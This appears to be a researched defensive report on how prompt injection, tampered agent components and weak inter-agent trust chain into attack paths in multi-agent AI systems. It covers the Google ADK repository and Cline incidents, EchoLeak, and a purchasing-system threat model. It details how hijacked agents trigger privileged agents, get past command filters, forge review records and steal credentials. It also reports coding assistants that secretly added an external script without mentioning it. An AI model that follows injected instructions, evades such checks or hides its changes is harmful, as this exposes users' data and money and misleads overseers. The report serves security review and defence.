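# How Supply-Chain, Communication and Goal-Hijack Weaknesses Combine into Attack Paths in Multi-Agent AI Systems

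## What multi-agent systems are and how their weaknesses join up

An agent is a language model that pursues a task by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that pass tasks, results or messages to one another. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes these agents as holding delegated authority over tools, sharing memory that outlasts a single task, and coordinating through messages.

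These features can let an attacker do more than any single flaw would allow. A misleading web page does little damage if the agent reading it can only read, and it is fairly safe for a payment agent to accept requests from other agents as long as those agents behave correctly. But if the two agents are connected, a stranger's web page may mislead the first into requesting a payment that the second then makes. An attack path is a sequence of conditions and events that leads from something an attacker controls to a harmful outcome.

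### One task, three agents

Suppose an office manager asks a multi-agent system to replace a broken printer. The request goes to an orchestrator, which decides which agent acts next. An orchestrator can be an agent or a program, and here it is an agent. It asks a research agent to find a new printer. The research agent reads suppliers' web pages, compares prices and sends back a recommendation. The orchestrator forwards the recommendation to a purchasing agent, which holds the credentials for the company's payment account and places the order.

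The company probably wrote very little of this itself. The research agent reaches a supplier catalogue through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The catalogue's owner runs the server and also writes the description from which the model learns what the tool does. The purchasing agent loads a skill for purchase orders that somebody downloaded from a public marketplace. A skill is a reusable package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a kind of task. If another firm supplies the research agent, the agents may talk through a protocol such as Agent2Agent (A2A), where each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do.

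The agent supply chain consists of the models, tools, skills, connectors, packages and outside agents that a system takes from others. Snyk's *Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities* also includes prompt templates, datasets, agent registries and update channels. The exposure is already large. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) calls MCP the de facto standard for connecting models to tools and reports 99 catalogued vulnerabilities in MCP-related software for 2025 alone.

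A trust boundary is a point where information or requests pass between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. In the printer order, the supplier's page crosses one when it enters the research agent's context, the catalogue server's tool description crosses another when it enters the same context, and the recommendation crosses a third when it reaches an agent that can spend money. The third is easy to overlook because both sides of it look internal.

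### Why a model can mistake data for an instruction

Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. In SQL, the language programs use to query databases, a developer can send a command separately from a user's input, so the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no such mechanism, as David C points out in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page all reach the model as one stream of tokens, or fragments of text, and the model predicts each new token from all the tokens before it.

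Prompt injection is text or other input from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The attacker does not need access to the system. A supplier can reach the research agent by hiding text in a product page that the agent reads. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

Developers label the parts of a model's input, marking a web page as tool output and a request as the user's. But Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker mainly by how the text sounds, even when the label contradicts it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's stated outcome) rose from 2% where their measure of this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

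Training has made such attacks harder, though how much harder depends on the channel. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly in chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in content that an agent processes. At the higher rate, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one success about 85% of the time. Willison (2026) describes a test in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Opus 4.6. That result is encouraging, but it covers one assistant, which had explicit rules against acting on the contents of email, so it is weaker evidence about systems whose agents must act on what they read. Poireault's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP,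 the security community behind the categories below, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

An injection's effect depends on the authority of the agent it reaches. A confused deputy is a component that is misled into using its authority for someone who lacks it. For example, the supplier cannot spend the company's money itself, but it could use an injection to make the purchasing agent spend it. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack rather than count on a complete fix.

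In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes an attack involving two agents. A coding assistant holds a powerful access token for the code-hosting service GitHub, and the token leaks to a less privileged agent during a handoff. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent can then have it publish or delete a private repository. The attack depends on the token remaining valid after the task it was issued for. Tying the token to a single workflow and checking authorisation again at each action would prevent the attack.

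### The OWASP categories

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a community led by a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. It released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario credit hundreds of contributors, along with reviewers from the US standards institute NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and several large technology companies. The ten entries, coded ASI01 to ASI10, are kinds of weakness, and a single incident can involve several of them.

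Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* summarizes **agent goal hijack (ASI01)** as the redirection of an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. Prompt injection is a common way to cause it. In a variant of the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot that Sotiropoulos describes, an outsider's email contained hidden instructions. When the user later asked for a summary of the thread, the assistant compiled earlier messages and attachments and sent them out. The attack required an assistant that read outsiders' mail into its working context and could also send data externally with the user's permissions. The user never had to click on anything. Sotiropoulos's remedies include narrowing the agent's permissions, validating incoming content and separating duties.

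**Agentic supply-chain vulnerabilities (ASI04)** arise when third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries or update channels are malicious or have been tampered with. They differ from older supply-chain attacks because a component can change an agent's behaviour with natural-language instructions alone, without altering any program file, as Microsoft's red team (staff who test the company's own systems by attacking them) notes. A scanner that looks only for malicious code would miss these instructions. The category overlaps with ASI01. In Sotiropoulos's example, an attacker plants metadata that passes through a GitHub tool, and the agent reads the tool's output as guidance for its next steps. The attack requires an agent that trusts tool output and holds credentials for the repositories. The planted text passes from the tool's results into the agent's plan, and the agent leaks data or deletes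 a repository. Pinned versions and signed manifests protect against a tampered tool, but a genuine tool can still carry untrusted text, so its output needs checking too.

**Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07)** covers messages that an attacker can spoof, intercept or manipulate because the agents check authenticity or integrity poorly. An attacker might register a fake agent under a copied descriptor. If the other agents accept it as a peer, they send it privileged instructions, which the attacker can read or change. The boundary here separates the system's members from outsiders, and the remedy is mutual authentication with signed messages. Public evidence is thinner for this entry than for the other two. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a specific incident for ASI01 and for ASI04 but none for ASI07, although SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents*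 mentions 2025 cases in which malicious agents appeared in open directories and intercepted sensitive data.

OWASP's entry on **cascading failures (ASI08)** concerns the "propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin", as quoted in Adversa AI's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, so a cascade can start without an attacker. In one of Sotiropoulos's examples, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for an attack, other defence agents accept the alert, and together they shut down working systems. The false alert could come from an injection or a hallucination. An attack path, by contrast, starts from something an attacker controls and ends in a particular harm, and it may pass through only one or two agents. The distinction affects the choice of defence because rate limits and separation between agents slow both, but verifying a message's sender doesn't catch a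 legitimate agent's mistake.

### How one weakness supplies what another needs

| Weakness | What it needs | What the attacker has afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain vulnerability (ASI04) | The system loads an outside component without adequate checks on its origin or contents | Text or code in a place that the agent treats as guidance, possibly in every session |
| Goal hijack (ASI01) | The agent reads attacker-controlled content and acts on it as an instruction | Influence over an agent with real credentials and an accepted place in the workflow |
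| Insecure communication (ASI07) | The receiving agent accepts a message without adequate checks on its sender or meaning | A way to reach agents and permissions that were out of direct reach |

The right-hand column of each row can meet the needs of another row, in any order. Pillar Security, an AI security firm, demonstrated an attack path that begins with a component. Coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot and Cursor read "rules files", which are configuration files that steer their behaviour and that developers share in communities and project templates. According to SC Media, the researchers placed instructions in such a file, hidden from human readers. The assistants followed them, added an external script to the files they generated and did not mention the change in their replies. The attack depended on a developer adopting a shared file without checking it for hidden content, and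 it crossed from a public template into the assistant's own guidance. The matching remedies are allowlists, signed manifests and reviewing rules files as if they were code.

The order can also reverse in this case. If the altered files go into a package that other teams install, a hijacked agent has corrupted a component, and the path can start again elsewhere. *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* warns of this step from poisoned context to compromised code. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists a faster variant, in which an orchestrator pushes a tainted release to every connected agent. *Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Attack Surface* (2026) describes the extreme form, a "Viral Agent Loop" in which agents pass malicious instructions to one another without any flaw in the code. These are all forms of lateral movement, the spread of a compromise from one agent, application or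 user to another.

Messages between agents often form the middle of an attack path. Suppose a product page has hijacked the research agent, which now recommends a fraudulent supplier. Its message to the orchestrator passes a signature check because the message is authentic and was not altered in transit. An individual draft submitted to the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, makes the general point that protecting channels and endpoints does not ensure that the context is intact or that intermediaries can be trusted. A compromised agent may also overstate its role by claiming permissions it does not have to an orchestrator that does not verify them independently. Microsoft's red team calls this inter-agent trust escalation and likens it to a confused deputy attack carried out through natural language.

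Paths like these are hard to see from inside any one component. Chu (2026) observes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that a combination of authorised actions can cause harm even when no single action would. Microsoft's testers got past human approval with chains of actions in which no individual step clearly called for review. Approval screens can make the problem worse by showing only part of a workflow. Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which one agent's screen shows three tools and another's shows four, but no screen shows the full sequence of eleven.

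### Links, required conditions and alternatives

A link is one step of an attack path, together with the conditions that step needs to succeed. Security teams often group links into the stages of a "kill chain", but the conditions matter more to a reviewer than the stage names, because the reviewer can check whether the conditions hold.

Some conditions must all hold. For the supplier's page to cause a fraudulent order, the research agent must read the page, the model must treat the hidden text as an instruction, the recommendation must pass through the orchestrator, and the purchasing agent must be able to pay a new supplier without an independent check. If any one of these fails, this path fails. The chance that the whole path succeeds is the product of the chances of its links, each taken on the assumption that the earlier links have succeeded:

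P(path) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ given L₁) × … × P(Lₙ given L₁ to Lₙ₋₁)

Once an agent has adopted an attacker's goal, later links in the attack path that looked unlikely in isolation may become almost certain. Multiplying separately measured failure rates can therefore make a system look safer than it is.

Other conditions are alternatives, and an attacker needs only one of them. Galileo's *OWASP ASI01* lists crafted prompts, poisoned documents, deceptive tool outputs, forged messages between agents and corrupted external data as routes to a goal hijack. Blocking one route leaves the others open. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of working, an attacker who could try all of them would succeed about 27% of the time, and closing one would only reduce that to 19%.

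Published descriptions seldom say which kind of condition they mean. Microsoft traces many agentic risks to four abilities: an agent may follow instructions in unvetted content, use several tools in sequence, act under an identity delegated to it, and continue from one session to the next. An attack may not need all four, though the list can be read that way. EchoLeak, for example, did not need persistence, meaning the survival of an attacker's instructions beyond the session in which they arrived. Its essential conditions were an instruction from unvetted content and the authority to send data out.

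A condition can be required on one attack path and irrelevant to another. An attacker who forges a message directly to the purchasing agent doesn't need the supplier's page or a research agent whose model misinterprets it. But both paths to a fraudulent order require a purchasing agent that can pay an unfamiliar supplier without anyone checking.

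## A complete path reconstructed: the Google ADK repository

The printer order is an invented example, but at least one real system has a public record detailed enough to trace an attack path step by step: the code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) for Python, which many teams use to build agents. In August 2026, *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) described how a stranger could use one agent in the repository to trigger another with more authority. Lisichkin works at Pillar Security, the firm that disclosed the rules-file attack, and had reported the problem to Google two months earlier.

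The disclosure covers two attack paths, both of which begin with text that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The first ends in a forged record of code review and causes further harm only if a maintainer (one of the people who run the project) merges the attacker's code. The second requires no action from a maintainer and lets an outsider read credentials on a build machine.

### Working backwards from the outcome

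Researchers often describe an attack in the order they discovered its parts, which may not be the order in which an attacker would use them. A reviewer can reconstruct the attacker's order by working backward from the outcome, asking at each step what had to be true just before it, until the answer is something an outsider controls. The reviewer needs to state the outcome precisely, because "supply-chain compromise" would cover both ADK paths, although they lead to different harms and different controls would stop them.

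Each step back gives one link, and the reviewer records the condition that link needed, the evidence that the condition held, and the control that would have removed it. The evidence may be a configuration file, a test on a copy of the system, an event on the live system, or an inference, and these types differ in strength. For example, a public configuration file can show that one job was able to start another, but not that a model would follow an attacker's instructions.

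The reviewer then removes each link in turn and checks whether the attacker could still reach the same outcome. If so, that link was only one of several routes. This check matters for the second ADK path.

### Two kinds of agent and one account

Anyone can contribute to a public GitHub repository by opening an issue, which reports a problem, or a pull request, which proposes a change to the code. Maintainers review pull requests and merge the ones they accept. They can also set up workflows, which are automated jobs that GitHub runs on a temporary machine, called a runner, when a certain event occurs.

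Some of the ADK workflows started agents. A triage agent ran whenever an outsider opened a pull request, and it had only three tools, which let it read the pull request, add a label and add a comment. Other agents, built on Google's Gemini models, could review code or carry out a free-form request, but they started only when someone with a recognised role in the project posted a comment addressed to them.

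The triage agent posted its comments from a user account, adk-bot, rather than as an ordinary GitHub bot. The ADK team had given it this account and a personal access token, a credential that lets software act as a particular user. The gate in front of the Gemini agents checked the commenter's status, and adk-bot was a collaborator on the repository, so its comments would pass.

This made the triage agent a confused deputy, because an outsider who could influence what it wrote might get it to summon the privileged agents. The comment really would come from a collaborator's account, so it would pass the identity check, just as the hijacked research agent's recommendation passes a signature check in the printer example.

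### The first path: a forged record of review

Lisichkin tested whether the attack could pass from one agent to the other in a replica, using a Pillar researcher's own account in place of adk-bot. The triage agent ignored the first injection but followed a later one. It posted a comment that started the privileged workflow, and the privileged agent then acted on the attacker's request.

There is also some evidence from the live repository, where another researcher had already made Google's triage agent include a harmless marker in a public comment. This showed that outsiders could influence what the agent wrote. Anyone could also see the gate's rules and adk-bot's status. Nobody has reported a complete run on Google's own repository, with the live triage agent triggering the live Gemini agent.

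Pillar describes the finding as the "first practical, real-world case of agent-to-agent exploitation". The agents and their configuration were real, but the exploitation took place in a laboratory. In the abstract for *I'll just call you*, a poster at the security conference DEF CON, Lisichkin makes the softer claim that it is "one of the first documented" paths of its kind. Both descriptions are the finder's own.

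The privileged agent seemed to have access only to a GitHub MCP server with a limited set of operations. In the replica, however, the agent listed a tool for running shell commands. Lisichkin at first took this for a false claim, then found that the configuration lacked the setting that restricts built-in tools. The agent could therefore run any command on the runner, where it also had access to the job's GitHub token. An agent's list of its tools is weak evidence, but here it led to a configuration error that a reader of the workflow file had missed.

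The token could write to issues and pull requests but could not push code. Its holder could edit other people's comments and submit or dismiss reviews, so the permissions were stronger than Lisichkin initially thought. Some of these operations were unavailable through the MCP server, so an attacker with the token could do more than the agent's intended tools allowed. A repository setting also let GitHub's automation account approve changes, and Lisichkin found a past pull request that the account had approved.

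Together these permissions were enough to falsify the history of a pull request. Suppose an attacker has proposed a malicious change and a collaborator has asked a colleague to review it. The token works across the whole repository, so the attacker could use an injection in a different pull request to alter this one. They could rewrite the collaborator's comment, add an automated approval and withdraw the request for human review. A maintainer would then see what looked like a completed review. Lisichkin staged this result in a test project.

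The path stops there unless a maintainer merges the change, so Google paid no reward. The panel for its open-source vulnerability programme noted that pull requests are "not automatically merged after a bot review", and said the programme does not reward reports of supply-chain compromises that depend on social engineering (deceiving a person). It credited the finding on its Honorable Mentions page. Google also said that other internal processes would have prevented exploitation unless the attacker used further social engineering.

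Google was right that the token could not merge code. But the maintainer's decision was not an independent safeguard, because the maintainer would be relying on the record that the attacker had altered. The forgery presumably makes a mistaken merge more likely, but how much more likely is unknown, since Lisichkin did not test the forged record on maintainers who did not know it was forged.

### The second path: credentials on the build machine

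Over the weekend after the first discovery, the ADK team added another agent, built with the software development kit for Google's Antigravity agent platform. Two workflows used it. The analysis workflow ran automatically when an outsider opened or updated an issue or pull request. The fix workflow wrote code for an issue and opened a pull request, but only after a trusted person asked for it in a comment.

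The analysis agent also commented as adk-bot, so an injection in an issue could lead the agent to post the request that started the fix workflow, through the same gap as before.

The new agent could run only commands that began with one of two approved developer tools and contained none of a list of special characters. This filter was too weak because it did not cover the agent's separate ability to write files, and because the approved tools could launch other programs. An attacker might not need to evade the filter, because the approved tools already ran with adk-bot's token. A hijacked agent could use the tools' normal functions to make changes on GitHub under that account's name.

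According to Lisichkin, an outsider could run arbitrary commands on the runner by opening an issue. The runner's environment held adk-bot's token, a Google API key and the key to a Google Cloud service account, which is an account used by software. A video that Lisichkin sent to Google shows an injection in an issue leading to the theft of the adk-bot token. The attack doesn't require a maintainer to approve or merge anything.

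According to Lisichkin, the analysis workflow already had the adk-bot token and Google Cloud credentials in its environment, and it ran the same agent script, with the same weak filter, as the fix workflow. An attacker who wanted only those credentials could probably have taken them there without triggering the fix workflow. The jump between agents added access to a job meant for writing code. Repairing only the gate between the two workflows might have left the credentials exposed.

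It is less clear what the stolen credentials would have allowed. The fix workflow's file granted permission to write to the repository's contents, but that permission applied to a temporary token that the workflow did not use. What mattered was the scope of adk-bot's own token. Lisichkin could not determine that scope from public information, so the token may or may not have allowed a push to the main branch. An entry in the disclosure timeline for 2 July calls the token "broadly scoped" but gives no basis for this.

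Google later confirmed that the service account behind the cloud key had access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI models, within a project dedicated to managing GitHub. It judged the security impact to be reduced because code went through a further internal import and review before reaching Google's codebase. That review makes malicious code less of a concern, but it would not have stopped a thief from using the cloud key.

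### The links, their conditions and their controls

The table lists the links in the order an attacker would need them. The controls are based on Lisichkin's recommendations where these apply, and otherwise on the condition itself.

| Link | Path | Condition it needed | Why the condition looked reasonable alone | Control that would have removed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider's text reaches an agent | Both | Opening an issue or pull request starts an agent that reads it | Sorting contributions from strangers is the agent's job | Start the agent only after a maintainer has looked at the text |
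| The agent follows the text | Both | The model treats part of the submission as an instruction | The agent has to read submissions, and the first triage agent had only three modest tools | No reliable control; assume that an outsider may steer the agent |
| A comment starts a privileged agent | First; optional for credential theft in the second | The gate accepts comments from adk-bot as it would a maintainer's | Collaborator status normally belongs to people the project trusts | A separate bot identity without that status, and a trigger that no agent can produce |
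| The privileged agent runs commands | First | The configuration does not restrict built-in tools | The agent appears to be limited to a GitHub server | An explicit list of permitted tools, without a shell |
| The job's token alters the review record | First | The token can edit comments and reviews across the repository, and automation can approve changes | The token cannot push code | A read-only token for the agent, with any comments posted by a separate job |
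| A maintainer merges the change | First | The maintainer relies on the forged record | A person makes the final decision | A required review by a verified person, which automation cannot supply or dismiss |
| The agent gets past the command filter | Second | Approved tools can launch other programs, and file writing is unchecked | The filter allows only two familiar developer tools | A few fixed operations in place of general command execution |
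| The attacker reads useful credentials | Second | Long-lived credentials are present on the runner | The agent needs to call a model and act on GitHub | Short-lived, narrow credentials, with the rest kept out of the agent's job |

No single workflow file showed all the conditions in the third column. The status of adk-bot was a property of its account, the gate was in another workflow, and a repository-wide setting allowed automated approvals.

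The second row has no direct remedy, so several of the other controls limit what a hijacked agent can do. Later sections cover those limits and which links to cut first.

### Reports and repairs

Lisichkin reported the first path on 2 June 2026, and Google accepted the report the next day. On 9 July Google confirmed that it had hardened the repository, but the published account does not list the individual changes. Google's reward panel gave its decision the same day.

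The second report followed on 5 June. The ADK team had removed the affected workflows by 2 July, and Google confirmed a fix on 21 July. Google had not yet decided whether to pay a reward for this report when Lisichkin published on 3 August, so its refusal applies only to the first path.

Removing a workflow breaks every path that runs through it, but a condition it shared with other workflows can remain. The ADK team had built its second set of agents around the same collaborator account as the first. If that account had stayed in use with the same status, a third set could have reopened the gap. Outsiders were also looking for such gaps, and Lisichkin gave Google a log of their injection attempts across the repository.

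### Cline, where an unauthorised release reached users

Neither ADK account reports any harm to users. An incident involving Cline, an open-source coding agent, came closer to the outcome Lisichkin feared. On 17 February 2026, somebody used a compromised token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Installing it also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, without the user's consent.

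The release stayed up for about eight hours. The security firm StepSecurity put downloads at about 4,000, and Microsoft observed a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day (The Hacker News, 2026). Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) describes OpenClaw as legitimate software and reports that the main program was identical to the previous version. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data. The harm was limited mostly because whoever published the release chose to add OpenClaw rather than malware, which the same token could also have delivered.

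Cline traces the weakness to December 2025, when it added a Claude-based agent to triage issues. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The triage job had few permissions and could not push code, but it shared a cache (files that jobs reuse to save time) with the job that published nightly test releases. Code running in the triage job could replace cached files, which would later be loaded by the release job, which had access to the publishing credentials.

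Separating test and production releases offered no protection here. Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that Cline used the same npm package for both, so a token for nightly releases could also publish a production version. He confirmed on a copy of the repository that an issue title could make the agent run code.

Khan reported the vulnerability to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after Khan published the details on 9 February, removing the vulnerable workflows within half an hour. It then deleted the wrong npm token. The management page it used to check showed no active tokens, although the exposed one still worked. The next day someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold valid credentials. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything. The unauthorised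 release appeared six days after that reply.

Cline confirms the vulnerable agent, the exposed token and the unauthorised release. The evidence for the steps between the vulnerable agent and the exposed token is less direct. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used public GitHub records to identify an issue that an unknown account had opened on 28 January with an injection in its title. That was 12 days before Khan published, and Bargury thinks the attacker had found Khan's public test repository. Khan separately noticed failures in the nightly release jobs between 31 January and 3 February that are consistent with cache tampering.

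These findings agree, but none of them directly shows the token leaving the release job. Khan called the triage agent "the most obvious path" but said that the entry point was unclear. Cline attributes the incident to the flaw, yet describes the injection as something an attacker could do. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly confirmed exactly how the token was stolen. The attacker probably used the injection route. The incident is firm evidence that a stolen release token can harm users, and somewhat weaker evidence that an attacker obtained one by hijacking an agent.

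With that reservation, the cases line up as follows.

| Link | ADK repository | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider's text starts an agent | Issues and pull requests | Issues |
| Agent follows the text | Shown on the live triage agent with a harmless marker | Shown on a copy; probable in the real incident |
| Influence reaches a more privileged job | Through a comment from a trusted account | Through files in a shared cache |
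| That job holds a useful credential | A job token in the first path, long-lived credentials in the second | A long-lived publishing token |
| Last barrier before users | A maintainer's merge and Google's internal review | None, once the attacker held the token |

The first two links are the same, and Cline and the second ADK path also both involve a long-lived credential. The last row explains much of the difference in outcome. Cline's production release process required a maintainer's approval, but anyone holding the npm token could bypass that process and publish directly. Cline has since replaced long-lived npm tokens with a method that ties each release to a particular workflow run, and it no longer uses caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also now tests whether revoked credentials have stopped working.

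A diagram of the messages between agents would have left out the connection in the third row. Cline's release job was ordinary automation with no language model, and it was connected to the triage agent through a folder of reused files. In the ADK repository, by contrast, one agent reached another through a comment that a person could have read.

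## Mapping the possible paths through a system

Working backwards from a known outcome recovers one path, but designers and reviewers need to find all the paths to that outcome, including those nobody has tried. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025) applies OWASP's catalogue of threats to multi-agent systems, and the *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* divides similar work into phases, from business context to threat identification. A reviewer who mainly wants to know how weaknesses combine can use a shorter procedure of listing the system's parts, drawing which parts can influence or trigger others, marking the trust boundaries, and tracing every route from an untrusted input to a harmful action.

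For example, a purchasing system might have four agents. A mail agent reads suppliers' email, summarises quotes and invoices for the orchestrator, and updates suppliers' bank details in a shared record. A research agent compares products through another firm's catalogue connector. The orchestrator drafts payment requests and decides which agent acts next. A payments agent holds the credentials for the company's bank account.

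A manager must approve every payment request that the orchestrator drafts, and most people at the company would call this the safeguard against fraud. But the payments agent also pays regular suppliers' standing invoices monthly, using the account numbers in the supplier record. Nobody approves these payments individually, because a manager approved each standing arrangement at the start.

The harmful outcome in this example is that the company's money reaches an account controlled by an attacker.

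### Listing the parts

| What to list | What to record | In the purchasing system |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Instructions, model, and the agents each one can call | Mail agent, research agent, orchestrator, payments agent |
| Outside inputs | Who can write them and which agent reads them | Suppliers' email, catalogue entries |
| Components from others | The owner, the version, and whether the owner can change it after installation | Catalogue connector, including its tool descriptions |
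| Stores | Every agent, program or person that can read or write each one | Supplier record |
| Credentials | The holder, the scope and the expiry date | Bank credentials, mailbox access, write access to the supplier record |
| Actions | The harm each could do and any check that comes before it | Paying an account, changing bank details, sending email |

Data stores are easy to overlook, as the shared cache in the Cline incident showed. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for modelling attacks on multi-agent applications that records messages between agents separately from information they exchange through a shared resource. It also records whether a channel's contents last beyond a single run, which helps a reviewer see where an attacker's text could persist.

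Software can draft part of the list. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads the source code of programs built with five common agent frameworks and identifies their agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and approval rules, and the connections between them. On a sample of 60 projects, it found a median of 17 parts and 28 connections per project. Two earlier tools found medians of 4 and 2.5 parts, and almost no connections.

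The tool works only on source code, so it covers neither finished products such as Claude Code nor agents that people assemble without programming. It would also miss facts that aren't in the code, such as adk-bot's status as a collaborator on the ADK repository, which a reviewer would still have had to look up.

### Drawing who can influence whom

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, define a multi-agent system as a directed graph, meaning a set of points joined by arrows:

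MAS = (A, C), where A = {A₁, …, Aₙ} and C = {cᵢⱼ : 1 ≤ i, j ≤ n}

A is the set of agents and C is the set of connections, where cᵢⱼ runs from agent i to agent j. Connections have a direction because one agent may be able to influence another that cannot influence it back.

Besides the points in this definition, the graph should include outside inputs, components, stores, harmful actions and any person who approves something. For each pair of points, a reviewer asks whether the first can change what the second reads or cause the second to act. If it can do either, the reviewer draws an arrow from the first to the second to mark a possible link in an attack path.

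For ordinary software, a reviewer might draw one map of how data moves and another of the order in which instructions run. With agents, the two are "unavoidably intertwined", according to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026). The reviewer should therefore treat an arrow labelled "sends a summary" as one that may also carry instructions.

The same applies to progress reports and error messages, as Triedman and colleagues showed in tests of three multi-agent frameworks. Their attack needed an agent that read outside content, an orchestrator that chose the next agent based on other agents' reports, and an agent that could run code. A trusted agent included the attacker's content from a web page or file in its report, and the orchestrator then called the agent that ran code. A malicious web page led the systems to run malicious code in 45–64% of attempts, averaged across models, while earlier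 kinds of injection almost never did. These rates date from 2025, and current models may resist better. The remedy is to treat any report that draws on outside content as untrusted and to require separate authorisation before code runs.

The purchasing system has eleven arrows:

| From | To | What passes along the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers' email | Mail agent | Messages that anyone can send |
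| Catalogue connector | Research agent | Product data and tool descriptions |
| Mail agent | Orchestrator | Summaries of email |
| Research agent | Orchestrator | Product recommendations |
| Orchestrator | Mail agent | Tasks, including updates to the supplier record |
| Orchestrator | Research agent | Research tasks |
| Orchestrator | Manager | Payment requests |
| Manager | Payments agent | Approved requests |
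| Mail agent | Supplier record | New or changed bank details |
| Supplier record | Payments agent | Account numbers for standing invoices |
| Payments agent | Bank | Payments |

Some systems need more arrows on the map than their design suggests. In every arrangement Triedman and colleagues tested, each agent could see part of the history of what the others had done. If the purchasing agents shared a history like this, the mail agent could influence the payments agent without going through the orchestrator or the supplier record.

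The reviewer then marks the arrows that cross a trust boundary. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists places to look: where outside content, retrieved documents or stored memories reach an agent; where an agent uses a tool or the machine it runs on; where one agent contacts another; and where a developer installs something from a registry.

In the purchasing system, the email and the connector clearly cross a boundary. The two agents' reports to the orchestrator also cross one, because they carry outsiders' content to an agent that can request payments. The least obvious crossing is from the supplier record to the payments agent. The record is the company's own database, but some of its contents came from email that anyone could have sent.

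### Tracing the paths

To trace the paths, the reviewer starts at each untrusted input and follows the arrows forward, abandoning a route when it returns to a point it has already passed. Four routes in the purchasing system reach the bank:

| Starting point | Route | Does the manager see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Mail agent → orchestrator → manager → payments agent → bank | Yes |
| Connector | Research agent → orchestrator → manager → payments agent → bank | Yes |
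| Email | Mail agent → supplier record → payments agent → bank | No |
| Connector | Research agent → orchestrator → mail agent → supplier record → payments agent → bank | No |

The short route through the supplier record avoids the obvious checkpoint. It requires a mail agent that changes bank details based on an email, and a payments agent that uses the record without checking it. The mail agent copies false details from an outside email into a company database, and the next monthly payment goes to the wrong account. This route may not need a prompt injection, since updating bank details is part of the mail agent's job and a false statement could be enough. A filter that looks for hidden instructions could therefore miss it. A person can prevent this by confirming any change with the supplier, using contact details the company already had.

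The longer route through the record is easier to miss because the research agent cannot access the record directly. It would have to get the orchestrator to give the mail agent an update task. This extra condition probably makes the route harder to use, but the reviewer should keep it on the map until someone has checked whether the orchestrator would assign that task.

The other two routes pass through the manager but don't necessarily end there. The manager decides based on text that a hijacked agent may have influenced, as with the forged review record in the ADK repository.

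Each link also has its own conditions, which a plain arrow doesn't show. Gandhi and colleagues use a logical attack graph, which contains facts about the system and rules stating which facts together let an attacker reach a goal. Reaching one goal can be a condition for the next rule. The graph distinguishes conditions that must all hold from those that are alternatives.

One application of the method was to a trip planner with three agents. The attack needed a request containing an attacker's instruction, no check on that request, and a research agent that would visit the site named in the request. Content from the site entered the finished itinerary, which could then send a traveller to a dangerous place. The remedies are to check the request and limit which sites the research agent may use. The graph for this short attack contained twelve facts, three rules and three goals.

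The trip planner example shows that the method can represent a multi-step attack, but it's weak evidence that the method would discover an unfamiliar one, because Gandhi and colleagues wrote the rules for the attack they were modelling. The method also ranks paths by multiplying risk scores, which doesn't account for dependence between links, and some of those scores come from success rates measured in other settings.

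A route on a map also doesn't prove that an attack would work. Wang and colleagues ran their tool on 5,399 agent programs and found that 238 of them (4.4%) had at least one route from a prompt to a sensitive tool. The most common action at the end of these routes was sending data outside the system. The tool deliberately includes every route the code permits, whether or not a model would ever take it. A reviewer can use the results to decide what to test, but not to estimate how many of these programs an attacker could exploit.

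### Finding a cut

The number of routes can grow quickly. A system with eight successive steps and three alternatives at each would have 6,561 routes. However, a reviewer can block them all without examining each one.

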